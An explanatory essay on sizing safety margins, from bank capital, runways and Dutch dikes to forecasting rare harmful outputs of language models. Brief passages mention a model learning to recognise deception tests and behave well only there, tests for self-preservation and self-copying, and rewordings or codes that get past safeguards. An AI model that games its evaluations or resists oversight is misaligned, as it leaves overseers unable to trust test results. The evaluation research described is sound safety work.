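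The replacement, set out in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, took effect internationally in January 2023. It starts with a measure of the bank's size based on its income and balance sheet. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion of this measure by 12%, the next €29 billion by 15% and the rest by 18%, so a bank with a measure of €35 billion starts from €5.37 billion of capital. Losses over the past ten years then scale the figure up or down, unless the national regulator excludes them. US regulators proposed in March 2026 to drop the old models and base this capital on business volume, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

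Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, argued that regulators should standardize banks' internal models instead of replacing them with the formula. They simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose true risk never changed, and found that under the 2016 proposal a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next by chance. The final formula may be somewhat steadier, since it dropped the extra weight that the proposal gave to losses above €10 million and €100 million.

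Peters and colleagues also note that the older simple formulas, which set capital as a percentage of gross income, had not been recalibrated since 2004. Capital under them stayed flat or fell even as operational losses became more frequent and severe. So a fixed formula can also go wrong, though outsiders can at least see the formula and compare its results across banks. Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, blames both banks and regulators for the end of the modeling approach.

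### Safety factors against calculated probabilities

Engineers have argued for decades about a similar choice, between fixed safety factors and margins calculated from probabilities. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor as the measure of safety. Strength and load both vary, so the ratio between them has a distribution, and a single safety factor describes only the middle of it.

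Two structures with the same safety factor can have very different failure rates. Suppose two beams each have an average strength of 200 tons and an average load of 100 tons, which gives both a safety factor of 2, and that strength and load follow normal distributions. If the first beam's standard deviations are 20 tons for strength and 10 for load, its load will exceed its strength about 4 times in a million. If the second beam's are 40 and 30 tons, its load will exceed its strength 2.3% of the time. The second beam is thousands of times more likely to fail, so an owner who knows only the safety factor can't decide whether to accept the risk.

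But the figure of 4 in a million relies on the normal curve being accurate about 4.5 standard deviations from the average, where the builder is unlikely to have any measurements. It also assumes that the supplier delivered the right steel and that nobody made an arithmetic mistake. Doorn and Hansson find probabilistic analysis useful for setting priorities and judging the effects of safety measures, but they argue that in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure. They therefore favor keeping safety factors, which can protect against errors that nobody has listed.

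A small chance that a risk calculation is wrong can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose an engineer calculates a failure probability of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Improving the design until the calculated figure is one in a billion would still leave about 10 in a million. Adding strength to cover the mistaken case or having someone else check the work would help more.

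The defense of safety factors also has limits, because a factor protects only against errors in the quantity it multiplies. Doubling a beam's strength may compensate for weak steel, but it won't stop the ground from sinking beneath the building. Similarly, a filter that blocks texts rated medium as well as high will still let through a request written in a code it can't decode, because it will rate that request as negligible.

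The existence of unlisted dangers doesn't determine how large a safety factor should be. Clausen and Cantwell describe safety factor rules as decision methods rather than standards of what is right, and suggest that people use them because they are simple and because decisions often can't wait for complete data. A factor of 2 may be a sensible way to finish a design on time even if it isn't the correct amount of safety.

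In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) considers that a Bayesian approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but notes that engineers still rely on robust design and quality assurance. For AI, a sensible combination is to calculate a margin as far as the data allow, add an explicit allowance for errors in the calculation, and publish the two separately so that outsiders can see which part rests on evidence. A single large multiplier or a single very small probability would hide this.

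### A reliability engineer's view of AI

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil risk assessor explains that industrial risk assessors usually have years or decades of records and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. The engineer concludes that "traditional risk assessment methods mostly fail" for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI. The review appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series that lets contributors speak for themselves.

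By the engineer's rough account, well-run refineries accept at most about a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a single death from any one source. When companies in mature industries can't show that an operation is safe enough, they don't start it. The engineer compares the refinery figure with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The engineer argues for a halt to work on superintelligence.

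That survey figure collects opinions about a whole field, and the engineer acknowledges that it can't be compared with one project's annual risk. The engineer's estimates of how much a ban or more research would help are also rough guesses. The criticism applies best to unprecedented catastrophes and is much weaker for frequent, mild harms, which a developer can count.

Engineers distinguish evident failures from hidden ones, and the distinction applies to both kinds of harm. A driver notices a flat tire immediately but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Training a model to pass tests for deception may turn an evident failure into a hidden one, by teaching the model to recognize the tests and behave well only there. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. A developer that runs 3 million tests without a failure would believe it had met a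 target of one in a million. But only the 30,000 tests the model didn't recognize would provide evidence about ordinary use, and the rule of three would then give a bound of one in 10,000.

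## Working out what each addition to the margin buys

A target failure rate determines how long a margin must be. To judge whether the last part of that margin is worth the money, a decision-maker also needs to know how much harm each addition prevents.

### The value of one more foot

An extra foot of safety area helps only the aircraft that would have stopped within that foot. Aircraft that stop sooner never reach it, and those that roll farther still fail. The marginal benefit at a margin m is therefore:

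marginal benefit = incident rate × density at m × loss per failure

The density at m is the share of incidents that end within the next unit of distance past m, which is how steeply the exceedance curve falls there. On the landing-overrun curve fitted earlier, the density at 1,000 feet is about 0.0158% per foot, so about one overrun in 6,300 would stop within the next foot.

Suppose an airport has 100,000 landings a year. At the historical US rate of 9.5 overruns per 10 million landings, it would have 0.095 overruns a year. Suppose also that each aircraft that rolls past the safety area causes $100 million of damage, an invented figure. Extending a 1,000-foot safety area by one foot then prevents 0.095 × 0.000158 × $100 million, or about $1,500, of expected damage a year.

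| Length of safety area | Share of overruns that pass it | Failures per 10 million landings | Yearly benefit of the next foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 feet | 17.4% | 1.65 | $4,700 |
| 1,000 feet | 5.5% | 0.53 | $1,500 |
| 1,400 feet | 1.8% | 0.17 | $480 |
| 1,800 feet | 0.57% | 0.054 | $150 |
| 2,000 feet | 0.33% | 0.031 | $87 |

Each additional 400 feet of margin removes about 68% of the remaining failures, so each step prevents fewer than the one before. Going from 600 to 1,000 feet prevents 1.13 failures per 10 million landings, or a century of traffic at this airport. Going from 1,400 to 1,800 feet takes the same amount of land but prevents only 0.11 failures over the same number of landings.

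Canadian data show the same decline. According to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations (Parts I, III and VI — RESA)* (2022), the 60 meters that every Canadian runway already had beyond each end are enough for 53% of the aircraft that leave the runway, and 150 meters are enough for 90%. The first 60 meters therefore cover about 0.9 percentage points per meter, and the next 90 cover about 0.4. The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends 300 meters for longer runways where possible. Extending the margin from 150 to 300 meters could add at most 10 points, or less than 0.1 per meter.

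The formula treats every failure as equally severe. That is accurate where the ground ends at a cliff. Elsewhere, extra ground also slows the aircraft that still roll past the end, so the formula understates the benefit. For a content filter, the density is the share of harmful requests that score just below the blocking threshold, since a slightly stricter setting would catch those.

### What a tenfold cut costs

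The table shows how much more margin it takes to cut failures to a tenth for each tail, starting from 1,000 feet. The bounded tail comes from the made-up record in the previous section, in which no overrun goes past 1,500 feet. In a Pareto, or power-law, tail, the share of incidents beyond a distance x is proportional to 1 ÷ x^α, where α is the exponent.

| Tail | Margin for a tenth of the failures | Margin for a hundredth |
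|---|---|---|
| Bounded at 1,500 feet | 1,342 feet | 1,450 feet |
| Landing-overrun curve | 1,812 feet | 2,630 feet |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 3,162 feet | 10,000 feet |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 10,000 feet | 100,000 feet |

On the landing-overrun curve, the first tenfold cut in risk takes about 810 more feet and the second takes about 820. An airport can plan for that, because the added distance hardly changes from one cut to the next. With a Pareto tail of exponent 1, each tenfold cut requires making the whole margin ten times as large. A decision-maker in that situation would do better to look for another way to reduce the harm.

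A heavy tail also makes the marginal benefit fall more slowly, though from a lower starting point. Suppose 5.5% of overruns pass 1,000 feet, as on the fitted curve, but the distribution has a Pareto tail of exponent 1 from there. The next foot of margin is then worth about $530 a year, a third of its value on the fitted curve. At 3,000 feet, another foot is worth $59 a year, compared with $5 on the fitted curve.

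### Where to stop

The total cost of a margin is what it costs to provide plus the expected damage from the failures that still happen. Adding margin lowers the total as long as the next unit prevents more damage than it costs. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

marginal benefit = marginal cost

For an exponential tail, this gives a formula for the margin. Let N be the number of incidents a year, L the loss per failure, k the yearly cost of one more unit of margin, and e^(−am) the share of incidents that pass the margin m. The expected damage is N × L × e^(−am) a year, and one more unit of margin reduces it by N × L × a × e^(−am). Setting that equal to k and solving for m gives:

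m = (1 ÷ a) × ln(N × L × a ÷ k)

The landing-overrun curve is close to exponential, with a ≈ 0.0029 per foot. If each extra foot costs $500 a year, the airport in the example should stop at about 1,380 feet, which is ln(0.095 × $100 million × 0.0029 ÷ $500) ÷ 0.0029.

The margin depends on the logarithm of the inputs, so an error of a given factor changes it by a fixed distance. Doubling the loss per failure adds about 240 feet, and so does halving the cost of land. An analyst who is wrong about the loss by a factor of ten will make the margin about 790 feet too long or too short. That may be tolerable for the length of the strip, but it also makes the failure rate wrong by a factor of ten.

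The number of failures a year at the stopping point is k ÷ (a × L), or about one in 580 years here, and doesn't depend on the number of incidents. A busier airport should therefore build a longer safety area, so that it has the same number of failures a year as a quieter one and a lower failure rate per landing. This supports halving a developer's limit per query when its traffic doubles, provided the cost of tightening its guardrails has not changed. That cost may well rise, since a stricter filter refuses more harmless requests when there is more traffic.

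The rule can also stop early and leave a lot of risk in place. With the Pareto tail described above and the same $500 a foot, it stops at about 1,030 feet, where 5.4% of overruns still get past. At $50 a foot it stops at about 3,250 feet, farther than the 2,200 feet the fitted curve would justify. So whether a heavy tail justifies a longer margin depends on what the margin costs.

### The height of the Dutch dikes

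The classic use of this rule came after a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in February 1953. A government commission asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. One of them, van Dantzig, notes in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) that until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. He instead looked for the height that minimized the sum of building costs and expected flood losses.

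Records of high tides from 1888 to 1937 at Hook of Holland, on the coast, closely followed an exponential tail, but the highest floods tended to lie above the fitted line. His colleagues therefore analyzed separately a group of storms that had followed similar paths. For those storms, halving the chance of a flood took 25 centimeters of extra height, compared with 21 for high tides in general. A tenfold cut took about 83 centimeters instead of 70.

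In his simplest version, the sea either stays below the dike and does no damage or rises above it and destroys everything behind it. He imagined setting aside a sum that would, with interest, cover all future losses on average. The best amount X to add to the existing dikes is then:

X = (1 ÷ a) × ln(p₀ × V × a ÷ (r × k))

This is the runway formula with a one-off building cost, which the interest rate r turns into a yearly one. Van Dantzig considered many of his inputs badly known, so he took the least favorable realistic value of each:

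| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| p₀, yearly chance of a flood above the existing height of 4.25 meters | 0.0038, or about 1 in 260 |
| a, rate at which that chance falls | 2.6 per meter |
| V, value of everything behind the dikes | 10 billion guilders, doubled to allow for lives and other "ideal values" |
| k, cost of raising the dikes | 42 million guilders per meter |
| r, interest rate minus economic growth | 2% a year |
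| Sinking of the dikes relative to the sea | 1 meter per century |

With these figures, the simple formula adds ln(235) ÷ 2.6, or 2.1 meters, for a height of 6.35 meters. His full version, which also allows for sinking and periodic repairs, gives 6.73 meters. He thought it rather pessimistic to combine so many extreme values, and several more reasonable combinations led him to about 6 meters.

Doubling the loss to account for lives and ideal values added only ln(2) ÷ 2.6 meters, or 27 centimeters. Applied to the 1953 flood, the doubling would have valued each life lost at about a million guilders, given material losses of 1.5 to 2 billion. Van Dantzig thought this value went far beyond any norm people would accept in all cases, yet any smaller sum that seemed acceptable would barely have raised the dikes. He concluded that the responsible authorities had to choose the multiplier, because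 it could not be derived from mathematics or economics.

Later economists found a mistake in how Van Dantzig handled economic growth. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls his solution "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig's repairs always restored the dikes to the same height relative to the sea, and so to the same chance of flooding. But as a country grows richer, each flood destroys more. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam (2009) argues that the government should keep the expected yearly loss within a constant range, which means the chance of a flood has to fall as wealth rises. This follows from the runway formula, in which the best failure rate, k ÷ (a × L), halves when the loss per failure doubles. A developer that gives an AI agent access to larger bank accounts should likewise lower the agent's failure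 rate.

### Changing how the margin works

Lengthening a margin moves the operator along a fixed curve, and changing the mechanism can make the curve itself steeper. An arresting bed does this at the end of a runway. The Transportation Research Board converts a bed into the length of ordinary safety area that would stop the same aircraft, in four steps:

1. Estimate the highest speed v, in meters per second, at which the bed can stop the aircraft. A formula fitted to 84 data points from the manufacturer gives v = 3.0057 − 6.8329 × log W + 31.1482 × log S, where W is the aircraft's maximum takeoff weight in kilograms, S is the bed's length in meters and the logarithms are to base 10.
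2. Calculate the deceleration in the bed, v² ÷ (2S).
3. Divide it by 2.156 meters per second squared, the deceleration assumed for an ordinary safety area.
4. Multiply the bed's length by the result.

For a 350-foot (106.7-meter) bed and an Airbus A320 with a maximum takeoff weight of 162,000 pounds (73,500 kilograms), the formula gives a speed of 32.9 meters per second, or 64 knots. The deceleration is then about 5.08 meters per second squared, which is 2.36 times the ordinary figure, so the bed is equivalent to about 825 feet of ordinary ground. On the landing-overrun curve, 36% of overruns would pass 350 feet of ordinary ground and 9% would pass 825 feet. The bed therefore prevents about three-quarters of the failures without any extra land.

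The answer depends heavily on the first step. The manufacturer's figure for this aircraft and bed is 75 knots, not 64. Using that figure directly makes the bed equivalent to about 1,130 feet, and only 3.8% of overruns would get past it. The two estimates of the failure rate differ by a factor of 2.4, although both come from the same company's data. The National Academies Press edition describes the method as simplified.

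A bed also does much less for heavy aircraft. By the manufacturer's figures, the same 350 feet can stop a fully loaded Boeing 747 only if it is traveling at 47 knots or less, which makes the bed worth about 445 feet. A separate National Academies Press study found that even well-designed beds slow a 747 less than half as sharply as they slow a small regional jet. An airport that sized its bed from an average over all its traffic could leave its largest aircraft with little protection.

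The Transportation Research Board lists other drawbacks, including a high initial cost, regular maintenance and the need to replace the bed after an aircraft uses it. It also describes a cheaper option, where the airport declares part of the existing runway off limits and counts it as safety area. This lengthens the margin quickly but leaves aircraft less runway to land on, which can make overruns more common.

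Airports can also reduce overruns instead of lengthening the safety area. If a better runway surface halved overruns, it would help any airport on this curve as much as adding about 240 feet of safety area. A company deciding how strictly to filter an AI agent's payments should make the same comparison, because requiring a person to approve each transfer might prevent more losses than any change to the filter.

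### When the stopping rule fails

The rule requires a figure for the average loss per failure, but a heavy-tailed loss may have no finite average. Suppose losses start at $1 million and a loss 100 times larger is only ten times rarer. The average is then infinite. Real losses have a limit, but the average depends almost entirely on where the analyst sets it. If no loss can exceed $1 billion, the average is about $62 million. If the limit is $1 trillion, the average is about $2 billion. In the runway formula, using the higher average would add about 1,200 feet.

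Past losses would give little warning of very large ones. Half of all failures in this example cost less than $4 million, and a record of ten failures has about an 80% chance of containing none above $2 billion. An analyst who averaged the recorded losses would probably get a figure far below the true average and stop adding to the margin much too soon. The analyst can at least calculate the margin under several limits and show the decision-maker how much the results differ.

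Irreversible harm causes a different problem. Van Dantzig's reserve fund makes sense for a loss that money can repair and that happens often enough for good and bad years to average out. He doubted that there were enough comparable risks to a whole society to justify basing the choice on an average. He also noted that flood damage does not grow in proportion to the flooded area. Beyond some point, a country would lack the resources to reclaim its land, and losses would jump. With still more flooding, losses would level off because the nation could no longer exist. He could not estimate where that point lay or how likely a flood was to reach it.

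One reply is to multiply the loss by some factor, as he did, but the factor is a judgment, and no finite factor is obviously right when the loss is the end of a country. Another is to take reversible steps first. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers after a bad month, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. It therefore has reason to learn from hosting a model before it releases one for download, even if the calculated expected loss is the same for both.

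The rule also adds up costs and harms without regard to who bears them. If a company pays for the margin but would bear only a tenth of the damage from a failure, the margin that minimizes its own costs is about 790 feet too short on the runway curve and allows ten times as many failures. An AI developer that counts only its own legal liability would make the same error. A safety measure can also shift harm to people outside the calculation. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, subtracts any risk that a measure transfers to other people from the measure's benefits. If a strict filter drives some users to a model with no filter, the developer should subtract the harm they do there from the filter's benefits.

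A dispute over Wellington Airport was about whose gains and losses to count. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Wellington International Airport Ltd v New Zealand Air Line Pilots' Assoc* (2017), the country's rules require a safety area of at least 90 meters, and of 240 meters "if practicable". The airport wanted to extend its runway and keep the safety areas at 90 meters, and it estimated that extra length would cost about NZ$1 million per meter. Its consultants concluded that longer areas would cost more than they were worth. Economists hired by the pilots' union replied that this analysis underestimated the benefits, but a reviewer hired by the regulator found it reasonable, and the director of civil aviation accepted 90 meters.

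The court ruled against the director and the airport. The law had called for safety "at a reasonable cost" until parliament removed that phrase in 2004. According to NBR's *Supreme Court rejects Wellington Airport's runway extension appeal*, the judges held that the director could not assess practicability "solely by reference to" the airport's costs and the added safety. The director also had to consider the airport's gain from a longer runway, which might justify spending more on safety (RNZ, 2017). Under the plain stopping rule, that gain would not affect whether to add the last meter of safety area. The court in effect treated the extension and its safety area as one project, which seems right when the same company creates the risk and profits from it. Wellington later announced that it would install arresting beds. According to *Swerving to avoid*, by the aviation industry group OPSGROUP,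 a typical bed in a 90-meter area has the same stopping power as 240 meters of ordinary ground.

People may also take more risk once they have more protection (risk compensation), as in the earlier examples of drivers with better brakes and pilots with spare runway. On the landing-overrun curve, extending the margin from 1,000 to 1,100 feet reduces the share of overruns that go past it by about 25%. If pilots became careless enough to cause 10% more overruns, the airport would still have 17% fewer failures. Overruns would have to rise by 33% to cancel the benefit.

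Risk compensation matters more when the tail is heavy. With a Pareto tail of exponent 1, the same 100 feet prevents only 9% of failures, so a 10% rise in overruns would cancel the benefit. Something similar could happen with AI if a company adds a monitor to an agent and then, feeling safer, lets the agent act without approval. A developer can investigate whether people respond this strongly by comparing the incident rate before and after the change. The developer should count attempts as well as failures, since a drop in failures could hide a rise in attempts.

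### Gross disproportion and fixed ceilings

British safety law deals with some of these problems by weighting the comparison toward safety. Under a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine, an employer may refuse a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE has no formula for what counts as grossly disproportionate, but some of its inspectors use rules of thumb. Their starting point is that a measure to protect workers may cost up to three times its benefits before an employer can refuse it. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

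In the stopping rule, such a factor multiplies the loss per failure. A factor of 2 lengthens the runway margin in the example from 1,380 to about 1,620 feet, and a factor of 10 to about 2,170 feet. If the tail is exponential, the failure rate at the stopping point is divided by exactly the chosen factor. The factor can compensate for moderate errors in the loss estimate and for harms it leaves out, but not for an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. HSE also expects employers to vary their assumptions when they use a cost-benefit analysis to reject a measure, and does not accept the analysis as the only argument.

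Canada's runway rule would pass only under the most generous of these factors. The Canada Gazette puts the cost of the longer safety areas at C$26.6 million and the benefits that can be expressed in money at C$5.0 million. Those benefits come from making an estimated six accidents less severe over 20 years. Costs are 5.3 times the benefits, largely because of one airport with unusual terrain. The government adopted the rule anyway, citing passenger safety and the international standard, but limited it to busy airports and allowed arresting beds as a substitute. Under a plain stopping rule, the package as a whole would have failed, but the work at most of the airports might have passed.

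A fixed ceiling on the failure rate can require a longer margin than the stopping rule does. The simplest way to combine the two is to calculate both margins and build the longer one. In the example, stopping at 1,380 feet leaves about 1.7 failures per 100 million landings, while a ceiling of one per 100 million requires the 1,585 feet calculated earlier. The last foot costs $500 a year and prevents about $280 of expected damage, so the airport pays about 1.8 times the benefit for it. Even the lowest of the British factors would allow that ratio. When a ceiling implies a ratio of 50 or 100, the decision-maker should check whether the loss estimate is too low, whether another mechanism would be cheaper, or whether the activity is worth doing at all.

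## Forecasting rare failures of language models

The runway and dike curves came from records of real events. Before a release, a developer has to build its curve from tests, which cover far fewer queries than later use. If a model passes 1,000 test queries, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean three million failures a day.

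A much larger test may still miss rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about 100.

### Elicitation probability

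Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this variation to get more information from each test query. It measures the query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior.

Suppose two test queries both get a safe answer. The developer then samples each one many times and finds that the first produces a harmful answer once in a million tries and the second once in 100. Both passed the ordinary test, but the second came much closer to failing. So even if no query fails the test, the developer can measure how close each one came to failing and extrapolate the tail of that distribution.

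If users send each query once, the failure rate per query is the average elicitation probability of those queries.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues call their forecast the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the standard distributions in extreme value theory. It has six steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
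3. Rank the scores and estimate the share of all queries that would exceed each one. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score gets a share of 1 in 1,001, the next 2 in 1,001, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that exceed ψ.
5. Extend the line to find Q, the score that one query in n exceeds.
6. Convert Q back into a probability: p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

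The double logarithm in step 2 ensures that any score, however high, converts back to a probability below 100%, whereas a straight line through raw probabilities would eventually pass 100%.

For step 5, set S to 1/n:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b instead of log n + b in the last line, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with the plus sign. In an invented example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The line through these points has a ≈ −8.00 and b ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 queries, the correct formula gives a probability of 2.1%, and the printed one gives 98.6%. The mistake is probably only in the text, since the printed formula would have made the forecasts far too high.

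| Queries (n) | Score that 1 in n exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 10 million | −0.78 | 11% |
| 1 billion | −0.21 | 29% |

The first two rows come from the test, and the others are extrapolations. In this example, no test query produced a harmful answer more than about once in 1,000 tries, but among a billion queries the worst would do so nearly a third of the time.

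A straight line means the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 in the earlier formula. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by analogy with how a model's errors fall as training grows, and by the theorem that the maxima of many distributions approach the Gumbel form. Neither argument guarantees a straight line for a particular model, so the case for the method depends mostly on its track record.

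The fitted line gives three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The table above forecasts this.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million exceeds 10%, so a billion queries would include about 150 of them.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each query once.

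Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A developer that looked only for bad queries to block would miss this risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, which had no assistant training. All date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old, so current models may produce different errors.

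For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation results instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

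The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts. More test queries also helped the Gumbel-tail method, but made almost no difference to the baseline. For deployments of 50,000 queries, the average errors, converted from logarithms, were:

| Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
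|---|---|---|
| 100 | 157-fold | 177-fold |
| 200 | 66-fold | 183-fold |
| 500 | 51-fold | 170-fold |
| 1,000 | 23-fold | 181-fold |

These errors are large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who knew only the 72% figure would badly underestimate how wrong a forecast can be.

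The Gumbel-tail method outperformed the log-normal baseline most on behavior frequency, where its average error was about 6-fold, compared with about 4,500-fold for the baseline. A small error in the height of the tail produces a large error in the number of queries that pass a fixed threshold. For aggregate risk, the Gumbel-tail forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by about 20-fold, compared with more than 300-fold for the baseline.

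A second experiment tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, then gave the same model multiple-choice questions under each set. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of about 15%, but the log-normal method also did well, with an error of about 32%. The probabilities of these behaviors were often already high in the evaluation set, so there was less to forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it would do with real tools.

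None of these deployments was more than 1,000 times as large as its evaluation set. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is twice as far on that plot as the longest extrapolation they tested, and a bend in the line anywhere along the way would make the forecast wrong.

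### Measuring the chance of a harmful answer

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because that is quick to compute. But a model can give the same information in other words. Repeatedly sampling whole answers took too much computation for the larger tests, but in a smaller one Jones and colleagues sampled them from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, though these deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

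In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They first took the answer each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | After 10,000 samples |
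|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the ordinary test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, and Olmo-3-7B failed on one of 313 requests. After 10,000 samples, Olmo-3-7B had failed on 56 requests.

An automated judge classified answers as harmful or harmless, with 10,000 answers to each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, it would report at least one harmful answer for about 18% of requests even if the model never gave one, which is close to the Olmo-3-7B result. The same error rate could not explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the general finding holds, but the lowest figures need human review.

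Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They create an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference. If the copy is 50 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one-fiftieth. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that probability, ordinary sampling would find no harmful answers in 500 tries about 95% of the time.

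The researchers could check the estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so nobody has confirmed the much smaller probabilities the method also produces, some below one in a billion. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

The wording of a request can matter as much as its subject. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. When they drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the most harmful rewordings. A developer that tests one wording of each request therefore samples too little of what users will type.

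They then used some of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one test query in 2,000 exceeds the probability threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries does is about 39%. Forecasts from a random 30% of the rewordings closely matched the results for the other 70%. But a random split puts different wordings of the same request on both sides, so the held-out queries were similar to the ones used for the forecasts. Holding back every version of some requests would be a harder test. This calculation also uses only the share of test queries above each threshold, so it forecasts a zero chance of exceeding the highest probability in the test set.

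### Queries that the test did not contain

Extending a line avoids that ceiling, but the forecast covers only the kinds of queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an obscure code that defeats a model's safeguards half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores would almost always come from ordinary queries. The forecast would then miss about 5,000 harmful answers per billion queries.

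Schwarzer and Niekum tested Gumbel-tail forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to a deployment of 2,050, about eight times as many, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

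Jones and colleagues had found the opposite, with forecasts more often too high than too low. Both results fit Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis. Random variation among the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high. A tail that bends away from the line can cause an error in either direction, and a rare, dangerous kind of query missing from the test makes the forecast too low. The queries in the earlier study came from a model following one set of instructions for each substance, so they were probably more alike than the prompts real people write.

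Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a median factor of 3.3 for a small model on the toxic prompts. The approach is promising, but a developer would still have to show that the highest scores follow the line for kinds of queries not included in the training.

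Other researchers search for rare failures in stages. If 10% of prompts reach the first level of severity, 10% of those reach the second, and so on through four levels, the probability of reaching the fourth is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a method of this kind to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Both models are much newer than those in the 2025 study. The probabilities apply to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

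Finding examples of a rare behavior also remains hard. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples of the behavior and fine-tuning the model on them. Collecting those examples is the main difficulty when a failure occurs once in a billion answers.

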